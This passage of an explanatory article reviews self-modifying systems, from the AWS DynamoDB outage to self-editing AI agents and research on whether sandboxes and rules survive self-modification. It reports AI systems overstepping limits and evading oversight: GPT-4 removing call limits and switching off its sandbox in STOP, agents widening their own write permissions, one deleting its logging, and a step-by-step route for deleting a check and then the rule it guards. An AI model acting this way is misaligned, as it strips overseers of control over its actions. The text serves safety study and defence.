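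Ten exploits are a small sample, but the test was harder than most because the attackers were trying to defeat the patch selection as well as the application. Against the other three exploits, ClearView could only shut the application down. That stops an intruder from taking control, but an attacker who just wants the service offline can achieve this by repeating the attack.

Selecting patches by their results also depends on what the detectors can measure. The patch that turns −4 into 0 prevents the memory error, but it may show the user the wrong entry, which a detector for memory errors would not detect. That risk may be acceptable in a web browser under attack but not in a payroll program. The learned conditions can also be wrong. If the table has 200 entries but no page used the upper half while ClearView was learning, a patch that enforces "0 to 99" would change the program's correct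 behaviour on the first legitimate page that uses entry 150.

ClearView came close to Horn's hope that systems would discover rules for themselves, and its patches were self-modification in the full sense. The patches were not open-ended, because people could predict that each one would enforce some condition observed in normal runs, though not which condition or how enforcing it would affect the rest of the program.

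### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents out computers, databases and other services. On the night of 19 October 2025, its automation broke one of those databases in northern Virginia, and the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). The automation wrote no new code and took only actions its designers had given it.

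According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), many other AWS services depend on the DynamoDB database. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB, too many to update by hand, so it had automated the job with two kinds of program. The DNS Planner monitored the load balancers, which spread requests across servers, and regularly made a new plan for which load balancers to use. Three DNS Enactors carried out the plans, running independently in separate locations so that the work could continue if one failed.

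Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It then updated the service's endpoints, the names at which programs can reach it, one after another. When it had finished, it deleted plans that were much older than its own. On that night two Enactors got in each other's way. The plan numbers here are invented:

1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the plan in force, which it is, and starts applying it. Unusual delays hold it up.
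2. Meanwhile the Planner produces many more plans. Enactor B takes plan 150 and quickly applies it to every endpoint.
3. Enactor A finally reaches DynamoDB's regional endpoint and writes plan 100 over plan 150. Its check is by now out of date.
4. Enactor B's clean-up deletes plan 100 for being far too old. The regional endpoint is using that plan, so all of its numerical addresses disappear.

From 11:48 pm Pacific time, programs that looked up the regional endpoint received no address. The next plan should have fixed this soon, but deleting an active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply any plan. Having three Enactors protected AWS if one failed, but didn't help when all three faced the same bad state. Restarting them would probably not have helped either, for the same reason that a microreboot doesn't repair a database.

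AWS's engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 am. By 1:15 am, temporary fixes had reconnected some internal services and repaired tools the engineers needed for the rest of the work. They had restored all the DNS information by 2:25 am. Customers could connect again over the next 15 minutes, as outdated records expired from their systems.

An Enactor was permitted only a few routine actions. It could apply a plan, retry after a delay, and delete old plans. These limits kept it from inventing an address or rewriting its own program, but they didn't rule out an endpoint with no addresses, because two permitted actions in an unlucky order were enough to produce one. They also didn't limit how many other services would fail as a result. Deleting an old plan is harmless unless something still uses it, in which case the deletion can disable a whole region's database.

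A Simplex-style rule would have restricted the result instead, by blocking any action that leaves an endpoint without addresses. It would have prevented the last step even if nobody had foreseen the sequence of events. But Enactor A's check was correct when it was made and did harm only because the situation changed before A acted on it, so the rule would work reliably only if the check and the deletion happened as a single step, with no chance for another Enactor to change the record in between.

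AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It said it would fix the timing fault and add protections against applying incorrect plans before switching them back on.

### Repairs that prolonged the outage

DynamoDB recovered in less than three hours, but the problems its outage caused lasted almost twelve hours more, partly because other automatic repairs made them worse.

EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, has a management program that holds a lease on every physical server and must renew it every few minutes. Renewals required the DynamoDB database, so many leases expired while it was down during the night. When the database returned, the program tried to re-establish them across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue, until the program stopped making any progress. AWS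 had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other fixes, engineers reduced the incoming work at 4:14 am and restarted selected machines that ran the program. The restarts emptied the queues, which worked here because the queues held nothing that anyone needed to keep. All the leases were in place by 5:28 am.

Health checks caused the next problem. A network load balancer tests the machines behind it and removes any that fail. That morning, new machines were going into service before their network settings had reached them, so healthy machines failed the test, left service, passed the next test and returned. This resembled the founders' worry about two managers that keep switching the same server off and on. These repeated changes overloaded the checking system, which delayed more checks and triggered an automatic response that withdrew capacity from entire locations.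 At 9:36 am engineers turned that automatic response off. The healthy machines went back into service, and the connection errors stopped.

Candea and colleagues could accept a 98 per cent rate of false alarms because a mistaken microreboot caused so little disruption and left the other components alone. The load balancers' mistakes did more harm because each one removed working capacity and added to the load on the system that was making the mistakes.

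Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, automatically tried to replace its machines when their login credentials expired. Replacements had to come from EC2, which could not start any, so the affected clusters stayed stuck halfway through the repair and could not answer queries, even after the database they depended on had recovered. Operators finished restoring them at 4:05 am on 21 October, more than a day after the outage began.

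Even a precaution against this sort of failure did not work. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account system if that system failed to respond. During the outage the system responded, but with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

Some of the changes AWS announced apply to the repairs themselves. It is building tests that exercise EC2's recovery process, and it will limit incoming work according to the length of the queue. It is also adding a "velocity control" that limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger the automatic response. This resembles Erlang's restart limit, but it limits the damage directly because it caps the capacity lost instead of the number of attempts. However, it can also keep failed machines in service. If a load balancer has 20 machines and may remove at most four, at least 16 are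 still working after a burst of false alarms. But if ten machines really have failed, six of them keep receiving customers' requests until a person steps in.

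## How do AI agents rewrite their own prompts and code?

ClearView could only write patches that enforced conditions it had already observed. An AI agent can write any code its language model can produce, including new code for itself, so nobody can review all the possible changes in advance. Most self-modifying agents therefore make a change, measure its effect and keep the change if the result is good enough.

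### The edit cycle

Suppose an agent fixes bugs in other people's software, and its only editing tool overwrites whole files. One cycle of self-modification could go like this:

1. The agent tries to fix 50 bugs and succeeds with 30.
2. A language model reads the logs. In six of the failures, the agent rewrote a long file to change one line and lost some of the other lines.
3. The model proposes a tool that replaces a single line, and the agent writes the code for it.
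4. The new version of the agent tries the same 50 bugs and fixes 34.
5. The system keeps the new version. If the score had fallen to 28, it would have gone back to the old one.

The 30 bug fixes changed other people's programs, not the agent, so only the new tool is self-modification. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of 108 methods. In their view, a correct bug fix does not show that the agent has improved. The new tool would show this only if it helped with later bugs.

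Of the 108 methods, 99 learn from the results of running code, such as tests, and 87 from records of what the agent did. Only five use human judgements such as code reviews. These records can be difficult to read correctly. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which 15 of 60 runs produced lasting new rules based on failures that had never happened.

Systems differ in how long they wait before adopting a change. Live-SWE-agent writes new tools while it is still working on a bug, so a tool can help immediately, but the evidence that the tool is useful comes from that one bug. Other systems first collect results from many tasks, which gives them better evidence but delays the benefit.

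### Editing text and editing code

The agent in the example could also have added the instruction "change only the lines you need" to its prompt, but the model might not follow it. If the new tool replaces the old one, the agent can no longer lose the other lines by overwriting the file.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MOSS* that editing code is more powerful than rewriting prompts, because the model follows each instruction less reliably as instructions pile up over weeks of use, and because some faults cannot be fixed by any instruction. For example, if the program around the model delivers a message to the wrong conversation, rewording the prompt will not redirect it.

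A spreadsheet test reported by Wei and colleagues supports this view. One method edited the agent's skills, which are stored procedures for particular kinds of task. Another edited the code around the model, and improved how the agent previewed spreadsheets, checked its output and recovered when a tool failed. With GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, skill editing raised accuracy from 29.9 to 66.2 per cent, and code editing raised it to 76.5. With the stronger GPT-5.5, skill editing reached 79.7 per cent and code editing reached 83.6. Code editing's advantage shrank from about ten points to about four, perhaps because a better model makes better use of written procedures. The test did not establish which method is better for the same cost.

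New code also has to save at least as much work as it took to write. In a simulated office job that Wei and colleagues describe, an agent wrote tools for looking up and summarising spreadsheet data. It used about 4,900 more tokens (the units of text a model processes) on the first spreadsheet than an agent without the tools. By the fifth, it had used about 110,000 fewer in total.

The main drawback of editing code is that a mistake can disable the agent. An agent with a badly worded instruction will usually still run, but one that breaks its own editing tool may be unable to repair it.

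### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice and use tests instead.

The researchers' first agent combined a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. They scored it on SWE-bench, a set of real problems in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of mostly single-file exercises in several languages. The model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet for SWE-bench, kept the same weights throughout.

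The system keeps an archive of versions and adds each new version that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Each iteration has four steps.

**Choosing a parent.** The system draws a parent from the archive at random, but with unequal chances. If an agent solves a share *a* of its tasks and already has *n* working children, its weight is:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

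The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents with few children. Here is how the chances would work out in an archive of three:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 9 | 0.050 | 23% |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 55% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 22% |

Agent A has the best score, but the system has already tried nine working variations of it, so agent B is more than twice as likely to be the next parent.

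In the diagnosis step, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent agent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, the parent's attempted solution, and the hidden tests that the solution did not pass. It must propose one improvement that would help with programming in general and write it as a feature request.

**The self-edit.** The parent carries out this request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.

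The child first attempts ten tasks, to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, it attempts another 140 if it solved over 40 per cent of the first 60 and ranks among the two best agents in the archive. Testing in stages saves money, since running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350.

Showing the hidden tests to o1 created a risk that answers would leak into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes by hand and found no sign of this.

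After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0 per cent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The system's changes to itself included adding a tool to view particular lines and replace pieces of text, and making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best one.

The researchers then removed parts of the design to find out which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores here come from a smaller set of 50 tasks:

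| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

When the starting agent made all the edits, SWE-bench performance still rose by 19 points, almost two-thirds of the gain in the full run. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the agent getting better at editing itself. The other 11 points may have, but the full run cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the run with a fixed editor, so extra computing could explain some of the difference.

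The archive made a larger difference. Without it, the system gained three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot, because every new version had to build on the latest one, even if it performed badly. The best agent's ancestors included two versions, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored below their parents.

Edits also failed very often. Even in the full system, only 51.3 per cent of the new SWE-bench agents could still edit code. As with mistaken microreboots, a high failure rate is acceptable when each failure does little harm. The broken agents were in a sandbox, nobody depended on them, and the system could choose another parent.

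The changes sometimes worked with other models too. When the researchers switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. But the best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, was only about one point better than the starting agent when both ran on Claude models.

These scores are now out of date. In August 2026, Zhou and colleagues listed several systems that solve more than 70 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, the set from which the researchers had drawn their tasks. One of these systems, MemCoder, solved 77.8 per cent.

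### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the instructions that told o1 how to diagnose a failure. People had written those instructions for programming tasks. This was reasonable while the agent worked on programming tasks, since a better programmer should be better at improving its own code. But an agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't necessarily get better at editing itself.

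In *Hyperagents*, a team that included some of the same researchers removed this restriction. Zhang and colleagues put two programs in one codebase: a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself. The meta agent's initial instruction was one sentence telling it to modify any part of the code. The meta agent could also see earlier versions, their results and the number of iterations left.

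The researchers tested the system on Polyglot, paper review and robotics tasks. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In robotics, it writes the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on rewards for walking forward and were then tested on rewards for making the robot raise its body as high as possible.

Each method ran five times. The table gives median scores on the final tests, out of 1, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The last column shows results for a Darwin Gödel Machine whose diagnosis instructions the researchers rewrote by hand for the new tasks.

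| Task | Starting agent | Hyperagents | Darwin Gödel Machine, customised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.084 | 0.267 (0.231–0.280) | not applicable |
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) |
| Robotics | 0.060 | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The differences between the last two columns are not statistically significant. The editable meta agent roughly matched instructions that people had written for each task. Without those instructions, the Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of 0.0 on both paper review and robotics.

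The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agent's judgement improved. The starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early gain came from learning that format. One later version accepted 99 per cent of the papers and was right 49 per cent of the time, so guessing in the right format would score about 0.5. The improvement in judgement was therefore probably closer to 0.2 than to 0.7.

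The same problem affects the comparison with a fixed meta agent. When the initial meta agent made all the edits, the median score for paper review stayed at 0.0 (0.0–0.130), and most of those runs may never have produced output in the required format. In robotics, the fixed meta agent reached 0.213 (0.180–0.348). The editable meta agent's 0.372 was significantly better, but the gap was much smaller than in paper review.

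The meta agents also built tools for themselves without being asked, including a record of scores and a memory for conclusions. In one run, version 55 of the agent judged 63 per cent of papers correctly but rejected too many good ones. Later edits made it more lenient, and version 66 accepted 94 per cent of papers and judged only 52 per cent correctly. The meta agent noted that the changes had gone too far and wrote explicit criteria for rejection.

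### A test on mathematics grading

To find out whether the meta agents had learned something general, the researchers moved them to a task they had not met before, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They stopped each meta agent from editing itself and gave it 50 iterations to produce a good grader. These are the median gains over the starting score:

| What the researchers transferred | Gain |
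|---|---|
| Nothing (initial task agent and meta agent) | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent, which suggests it had learned something about editing agents that also applied to mathematics. Agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same test.

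Here, too, the starting agent scored 0.0 because of its output format, so part of the gain comes from fixing the format. The advantage of transfer looks smaller in a longer test with 200 iterations and an editable meta agent. The system reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680) from the initial agent and 0.640 (0.550–0.720) from a transferred one, which was not a significant difference. The transferred agents clearly produced a good grader faster, but it is uncertain whether their final grader was better.

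### What stays fixed

Both systems can rewrite a great deal of themselves, but neither can change how its work is scored. For Hyperagents, the table follows the list that Zhang and colleagues give:

| Part | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools, memory and control code | Editable | Editable |
| Logging inside the agent | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure for deciding what to improve | Fixed | Editable |
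| Choice of parents | Fixed | Fixed, except in one experiment |
| Tasks and evaluator | Fixed | Fixed |
| Weights of the language model | Fixed | Fixed |
| Number of iterations | Fixed | Fixed |
| Time limits | Fixed | Fixed |

The researchers prevented the system from modifying the fixed parts for safety, to stop it from gaming its evaluation, and to make runs comparable. Logging inside the agent has no such protection, and in one experiment the Darwin Gödel Machine removed its own logging. The limit on iterations only loosely limits computing, because a hyperagent can rewrite itself to call the language model more often, so a later iteration may use far more computing than an early one.

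In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues made the choice of parents editable as well. The system began by picking parents at random, and the newest agent in the archive could rewrite the rule. In every run, agents soon replaced random choice with a version of a standard method called the upper confidence bound:

value = score + c × √(ln(N + 1) / (k + 1))

Here k is the number of children an agent has, N is the total number of children in the archive, and c sets the size of the bonus for agents with few children. Some agents later added their own rules, such as trying more unusual parents when progress stalled.

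Averaged over paper review and robotics, random selection scored 0.428 (0.407–0.432), the editable rule 0.491 (0.387–0.512), and the researchers' fixed rule 0.532 (0.384–0.586). None of these differences was significant. The researchers suspect that the agents' rules became too complicated to work consistently.

### How open-ended are they?

The edits in both systems are open-ended by the earlier definition. Their code is in Python, which can express any computation, and a run stops only when it reaches its iteration limit.

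The goal is much more limited, because it is a score on a fixed set of tasks and no agent can do better than solve them all. The Darwin Gödel Machine would stop choosing an agent as a parent if that agent reached a perfect score. In Hyperagents, progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, which Zhang and colleagues think may be due to the fixed tasks and scoring.

The language model also limits how far an agent can improve itself, since it both does the work and writes the edits. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench score from 50.0 to 59.5 per cent without further edits. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions could rewrite the scripts that train the model, but they did not try this.

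A plateau in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that self-modification must level off. A system with new tasks and a better model might continue to improve. Such a system would also be harder to assess, because people could not compare all its versions on the same test.

### Self-editing agents in use

Most of what everyday AI agents can edit is their own notes and procedures. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, two widely used programming assistants, have memory features that carry information about a project from one session to the next. Zhou and colleagues found that products tend to use editable scaffolding and stored material that people can inspect.

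OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are open-source personal assistants that people run themselves. *Code Is the Body* (2026) describes OpenClaw as organised around a workspace of prompt files, tools and skills. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that OpenClaw had more than 160,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by June 2026, and that Hermes had gained 140,000 within three months of its release. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use.

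Hermes modifies itself without being asked. After every interaction, a background program reviews what happened and creates or refines skill files. Some published accounts differ on what else it can change. Cai and colleagues list only skills and memory, while *Ouroboros* (2026) adds prompts and workflow. According to both, Hermes cannot edit its core code. But the skills it writes are executable, so it can still add new code without changing its core.

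Cai and colleagues' MOSS system lets OpenClaw rewrite its core code. It gathers parts of conversations that went badly, has a separate programming agent diagnose and correct the fault, and replays the same requests on a test copy. The user must agree before the new version replaces the old one. In a trial on four tasks, one round raised the average score from 0.25 to 0.61. The trial was very small, and because MOSS tests a change on the conversations it set out to fix, a good score is weak evidence that the change hasn't made other conversations worse.

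*Ouroboros* describes an agent that edits its core code while in use. A separate launcher starts and supervises it, and the agent's owner chooses one of three modes that limit what it may change in its code. Each change must pass a review. When the agent finishes one improvement, it can schedule the next, so it has no set number of iterations, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents.

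## Do rules and sandboxes hold when the system can edit its own code?

The autonomic manager in the timeout example could never set a wait longer than 60 seconds because it could not change the rule that imposed the limit. An agent that rewrites its own code may be able to edit such a rule, or the line that switches on its sandbox. Some researchers have measured how often language models make such edits. Others have tried to determine by proof whether a safeguard is reliable if the agent can edit it, and have reached opposing results.

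### STOP and the sandbox setting

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) reports an early measurement of self-improving code. The researchers started with a short program, called an improver, that takes another program and a scoring function, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code and scored each new improver by the average result it achieved on a set of programming problems. With GPT-4 as the language model, performance rose over the first few rounds, although the model's weights never changed.

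The researchers limited how often an improver could call the language model and the scoring function. When they wrote these limits into the improver itself, GPT-4 often left them out of its revisions, for "simplification". In at least one case, its code tried to set up a second connection to the language model with higher limits.

Selection made the problem worse. When nothing strictly enforced the limits, most of the early programs stayed within them, but the improver selected the programs that didn't because they scored higher. For example, if four candidates stay within a limit of ten model calls and score between 60 and 64, while a fifth makes 40 calls and scores 70, the improver adopts the fifth.

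To measure how often GPT-4 would remove a safeguard, the researchers added a sandbox that a single setting switched on, and had the model write 10,000 separate improvements. They counted every program that turned the setting off or used exec, a Python command that runs a piece of text as code. In a second version, a comment beside the setting warned against changing it. The table gives the number of such programs per 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

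| Version of the improver | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No comment beside the setting | 42 (31 to 57) | 12 (7 to 21) |
| Comment warning against a change | 46 (35 to 61) | 17 (11 to 27) |

The warning made no significant difference for either model. GPT-4 skipped the sandbox in 0.42 per cent of cases without the warning and 0.46 per cent with it. Its comments included reasons such as efficiency but nothing malicious. The count is rough because it comes from a search for two pieces of text, which misses other ways around the sandbox and may include harmless uses of exec.

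A violation rate of 0.42 per cent per program is low, but a system that writes many programs is likely to produce at least one violation. If each program is independent, the chance of at least one violation in n programs is 1 − 0.9958ⁿ, which reaches 50 per cent after 165 programs and 98.5 per cent after 1,000.

### Limits in a settings file

GPT-4 is now an old model, so its rate is a poor guide to current ones. In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) tested newer models in a more ordinary situation, where an agent can edit its own settings while it works for a user. An incident prompted the study. A user asked an agent to create a file in a folder where it had no write permission, so the agent added the folder to its own list of permitted locations and created the file.

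The researchers chose six settings that limit an agent, such as where it may write, who may send it messages and which commands it may not run. They wrote six requests that each named a change to one of these settings. Six more asked only for an outcome, such as being able to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, and the most direct way to achieve it was to change a protected setting. Every request gave the agent permission to change its settings.

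They compared three defences. One prompt listed the six settings by name and forbade the agent to change them. Another forbade the six effects without naming the settings. The third defence was a check in the program that saves the settings, which refused to save a protected change whatever the agent's reasons. These are the numbers of cases, out of 36, in which the model gpt-5.6-luna saved a protected change:

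| Defence | Request named the setting | Request named only the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 8 |
| Prompt listing the settings | 0 | 10 |
| Prompt describing the effects | 19 | 0 |
| Check when saving | 0 (23 attempted) | 0 (3 attempted) |

Each prompt worked only against requests that used the prompt's own vocabulary. Both prompts together still let through 4 of 36 cases, compared with 12 in the same run without a defence. Across two models and two versions of the check, agents attempted a protected change in 65 of 167 cases, and the check blocked every attempt. Permitted changes went through about as often with the check as without it.

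Without a defence, the model saved a protected change in 25 of 72 cases, or 35 per cent. Hossain and Mahmud designed the requests to lead towards protected settings, and in 17 of the 25 cases the user had asked for the change by name. They describe the other eight as compliance too, rather than initiative. The result therefore doesn't show that newer models are 80 times as likely as GPT-4 to remove a safeguard. With only six wordings of each kind, the exact percentages mean little, but the difference between the prompts and the check is large.

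The researchers point out that the check has a gap because it controls only one tool. The agent was allowed to enable a shell, a program that passes typed commands to the operating system. It could then use the shell to edit the settings file directly and make forbidden changes.

Attackers can also exploit self-modification. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a few poisoned training tasks can lead an agent to write lasting rules that disable its security checks. This is a new form of a problem that worried the founders of autonomic computing, that a system's policies could be altered. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) studies this risk for coding agents that learn from contaminated benchmarks.

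### Can a rule inside the program be certain to survive?

In July 2026, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, offered a proof that it cannot. The proof concerns a program that meets three conditions:

1. It can recover its own complete source code.
2. It can work out where each part of that code begins and ends.
3. At each stage it produces a whole new program, which then runs in its place.

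The program simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and modifies the code accordingly. If e is the present code, f the simulation, V the evaluator and M the part that makes modifications, the next version is:

e′ = M(V(f(e)))

V and M are parts of e, so the program can change them too. The theorem is that this program can become any other program through a finite series of changes, and that every version before the last can still modify itself.

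The proof constructs such a series using an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that stores every possible string of text in the program as data, one at a time, shortest first. Eventually the stored string is the target program, and a final change puts it into operation. Replacing the code that makes the changes takes more care, because a program may crash if it overwrites the instructions it is running. The program can avoid this by storing the new code as data, passing control to it, and only then overwriting the old code.

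This means that protecting a safety rule with another rule doesn't guarantee that it will survive. Suppose line 40 of an agent's code forbids it to spend more than $10, and a check on line 80 rejects any new version without line 40. The agent first deletes line 80. The new version still has line 40, so it passes the check. The agent can then delete line 40 because the check is gone. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that only a boundary outside the program, which the program cannot write to, can preserve a rule unconditionally.

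However, a designer could make line 80 also check that an edit preserves line 80 itself. If that check worked perfectly, it would reject both deletions. The proof avoids this by using an evaluator that accepts everything, but it gives no reason to think a real agent would adopt one. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang acknowledge that a stricter evaluator restricts the changes a system actually makes. Their theorem shows that a violation is possible within this kind of program, but not how likely it is.

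The probability that a system will bypass its sandbox can only be measured by experiment, because the length of the route in the proof doesn't predict it either. To reach a target program of 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits, the modifier in the proof first has to work through more than 10²⁴⁰⁸ shorter strings, which no computer could ever do. But GPT-4 needed only to change one word, from True to False, to switch off STOP's sandbox, and it skipped the sandbox in about one program in 240.

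Current agents also fall short of the three conditions. They can often read and rewrite their scaffolding, but they usually cannot access their model's weights, and Zhang, Yuan and Zhang find no evidence that current language models have the complete self-access the theorem requires. Even without meeting the conditions, an agent can change a rule stored in a file it has permission to edit. A machine-checked proof that the agent's code obeys the rule would apply only to the version that was checked, so it would not guarantee that the agent still obeys the rule after its code changes.

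### Would the agent have a reason to change its goal?

An agent that could change any part of itself might still have no reason to change its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) makes this argument precise. In the paper's example, an agent playing chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its goal of winning with one that gives full marks to every position.

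Suppose the agent expects to win 60 per cent of its games now, and would win 5 per cent if it no longer cared about its moves. Whether the command looks attractive depends on how the agent values the future:

| Type of agent | How it judges the change | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it would have afterwards | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, as if its moves would stay the same | 0.60 | 0.60 |
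| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for worse moves | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant one is indifferent and may type it by accident, and the realistic one has a strong reason not to. A realistic agent values an action like this:

value = expected [u(next outcome) + γ × (value, by u, of what its later self will do)]

Here u is the agent's present goal, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later outcomes less weight. The same u appears in both places, even if a later self with a different goal chooses the actions.

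Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing the best actions, every version it turns itself into will also choose the best actions by the original goal. Suppose the present version chooses optimally, and a possible successor would choose worse in some situation. Keeping the original way of choosing would do better in that situation and at least as well in all others. Since the agent gives every situation some chance of arising, the worse successor has a lower expected value, so an optimal agent doesn't pick it. The actual successor therefore chooses optimally too, and the same reasoning applies to every later version.

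Hibbard had proved a weaker form of this in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. The later theorem covers agents that also make changes they expect to be neutral.

The argument applies only to agents that foresee the effects of their own edits, and current agents often don't. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, only about half of the new versions could still edit code, even though losing that ability served nobody's goal. Such an agent resembles the ignorant type at least some of the time.

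It also needs an agent that always picks the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if each choice may fall short of the best by a small amount, ε. They measured how much value the agent could have lost by step t, compared with one that had not modified itself. When the agent can earn at most 1 point per step, the worst case is:

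loss = min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent has at most 10 points to lose. If it tolerates errors of ε = 0.01, its possible loss is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.03 at step 10, 1.7 at step 50 and all 10 by step 67. The possible loss grows because of discounting. A loss of 1.7 points 49 steps ahead counts as only 0.01 today, so the agent may accept a change that leads to it.

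Other imperfections are less dangerous in this model. If the agent optimises perfectly but its goal is slightly wrong, again with ε = 0.01, the worst loss is 2ε / (1 − γ) = 0.2 points, however long it runs. The loss from errors in its beliefs also has its own fixed limit. The model's results show that being nearly rational isn't enough for the guarantee to hold, but they don't predict how fast a real system would go wrong. They are worst cases for an agent that can make any change at any time and that nobody can correct.

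It is harder to test whether language models judge changes by their present goals, because nobody has written those goals down as a function. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six models rewrite their own prompts in 54 runs. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred as stated values in all six models' prompts and persisted in a run with more than 100 revisions, although the wording kept changing. Goal preservation would produce this pattern, but the study measured the text of the prompts, not what the models did. The models' weights also stayed the same, so a model may have produced the same values afresh each time.

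Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem protects the agent's goal but not the safeguards around it. Suppose an agent's goal is a high test score, and it scores 60 with its sandbox on and 63 with it off. Switching off the sandbox serves its present goal, so the agent can remove the sandbox while keeping the goal intact. Everitt and colleagues assume that the goal never rewards or punishes a modification as such, which excludes a goal like "leave the sandbox alone". The theorem also doesn't stop the chess agent from tampering with the chess program so that it reports a win.

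Goal preservation is also a drawback when people have specified the goal wrongly and want to correct it, because a realistic agent has the same reason to resist the correction as to avoid changing the goal on its own.

### Enforcement from a fixed part

Engineers can avoid relying on the agent's motives by enforcing rules from a place the agent cannot modify. Simplex worked this way, since its complex controller could not alter the switch that could take control from it. A recent example is the Infinity Machine, a self-improving research agent that Ganesan (*Infinity Machine*, 2026) used on problems in mathematics, quantum information and other fields.

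The system has an editable part, the "genome", and a fixed part, the "kernel". The genome contains prompts, tools, stored procedures, lessons from earlier work and the instructions for editing all of these. The kernel holds the scorers, the hidden test data, the budget and the archive of earlier versions. Under Ganesan's rule, anything the agent might have a legitimate reason to change belongs in the genome, and anything that would let it change its own grade belongs in the kernel.

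For each attempt at a problem, the kernel starts a fresh container, a kind of sandbox with its own file system. The network is off by default, and the agent cannot write to the system's files. The scorers, hidden data and passwords are kept outside the container, so getting around permissions inside it would not expose them. When the agent finishes, the kernel scores its solution in a separate container and relies on its own record of the agent's actions, not on the agent's report.

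The kernel also checks spending before every call to the language model, and by default it ends a run that has reached $4. A run at $3.95 can still make one more call and finish slightly over. Ganesan added this cap after a single run cost $7.15 and pushed a session with a $10 budget to $13.88. STOP had similar limits, but the improver could delete the ones in its own code.

When the agent proposes an edit to itself, the kernel first checks which files it changes. The kernel rejects any edit that reaches outside the genome, touches more than 12 files or alters a protected file by even one byte. Comparing bytes requires no judgement about what the edit does or why the agent made it, so a comment about efficiency doesn't affect the result. Zelikman and colleagues had to search GPT-4's code for suspicious phrases, and would have missed any they hadn't thought of. An edit that passes the kernel's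 checks goes on to tests of performance and cost.

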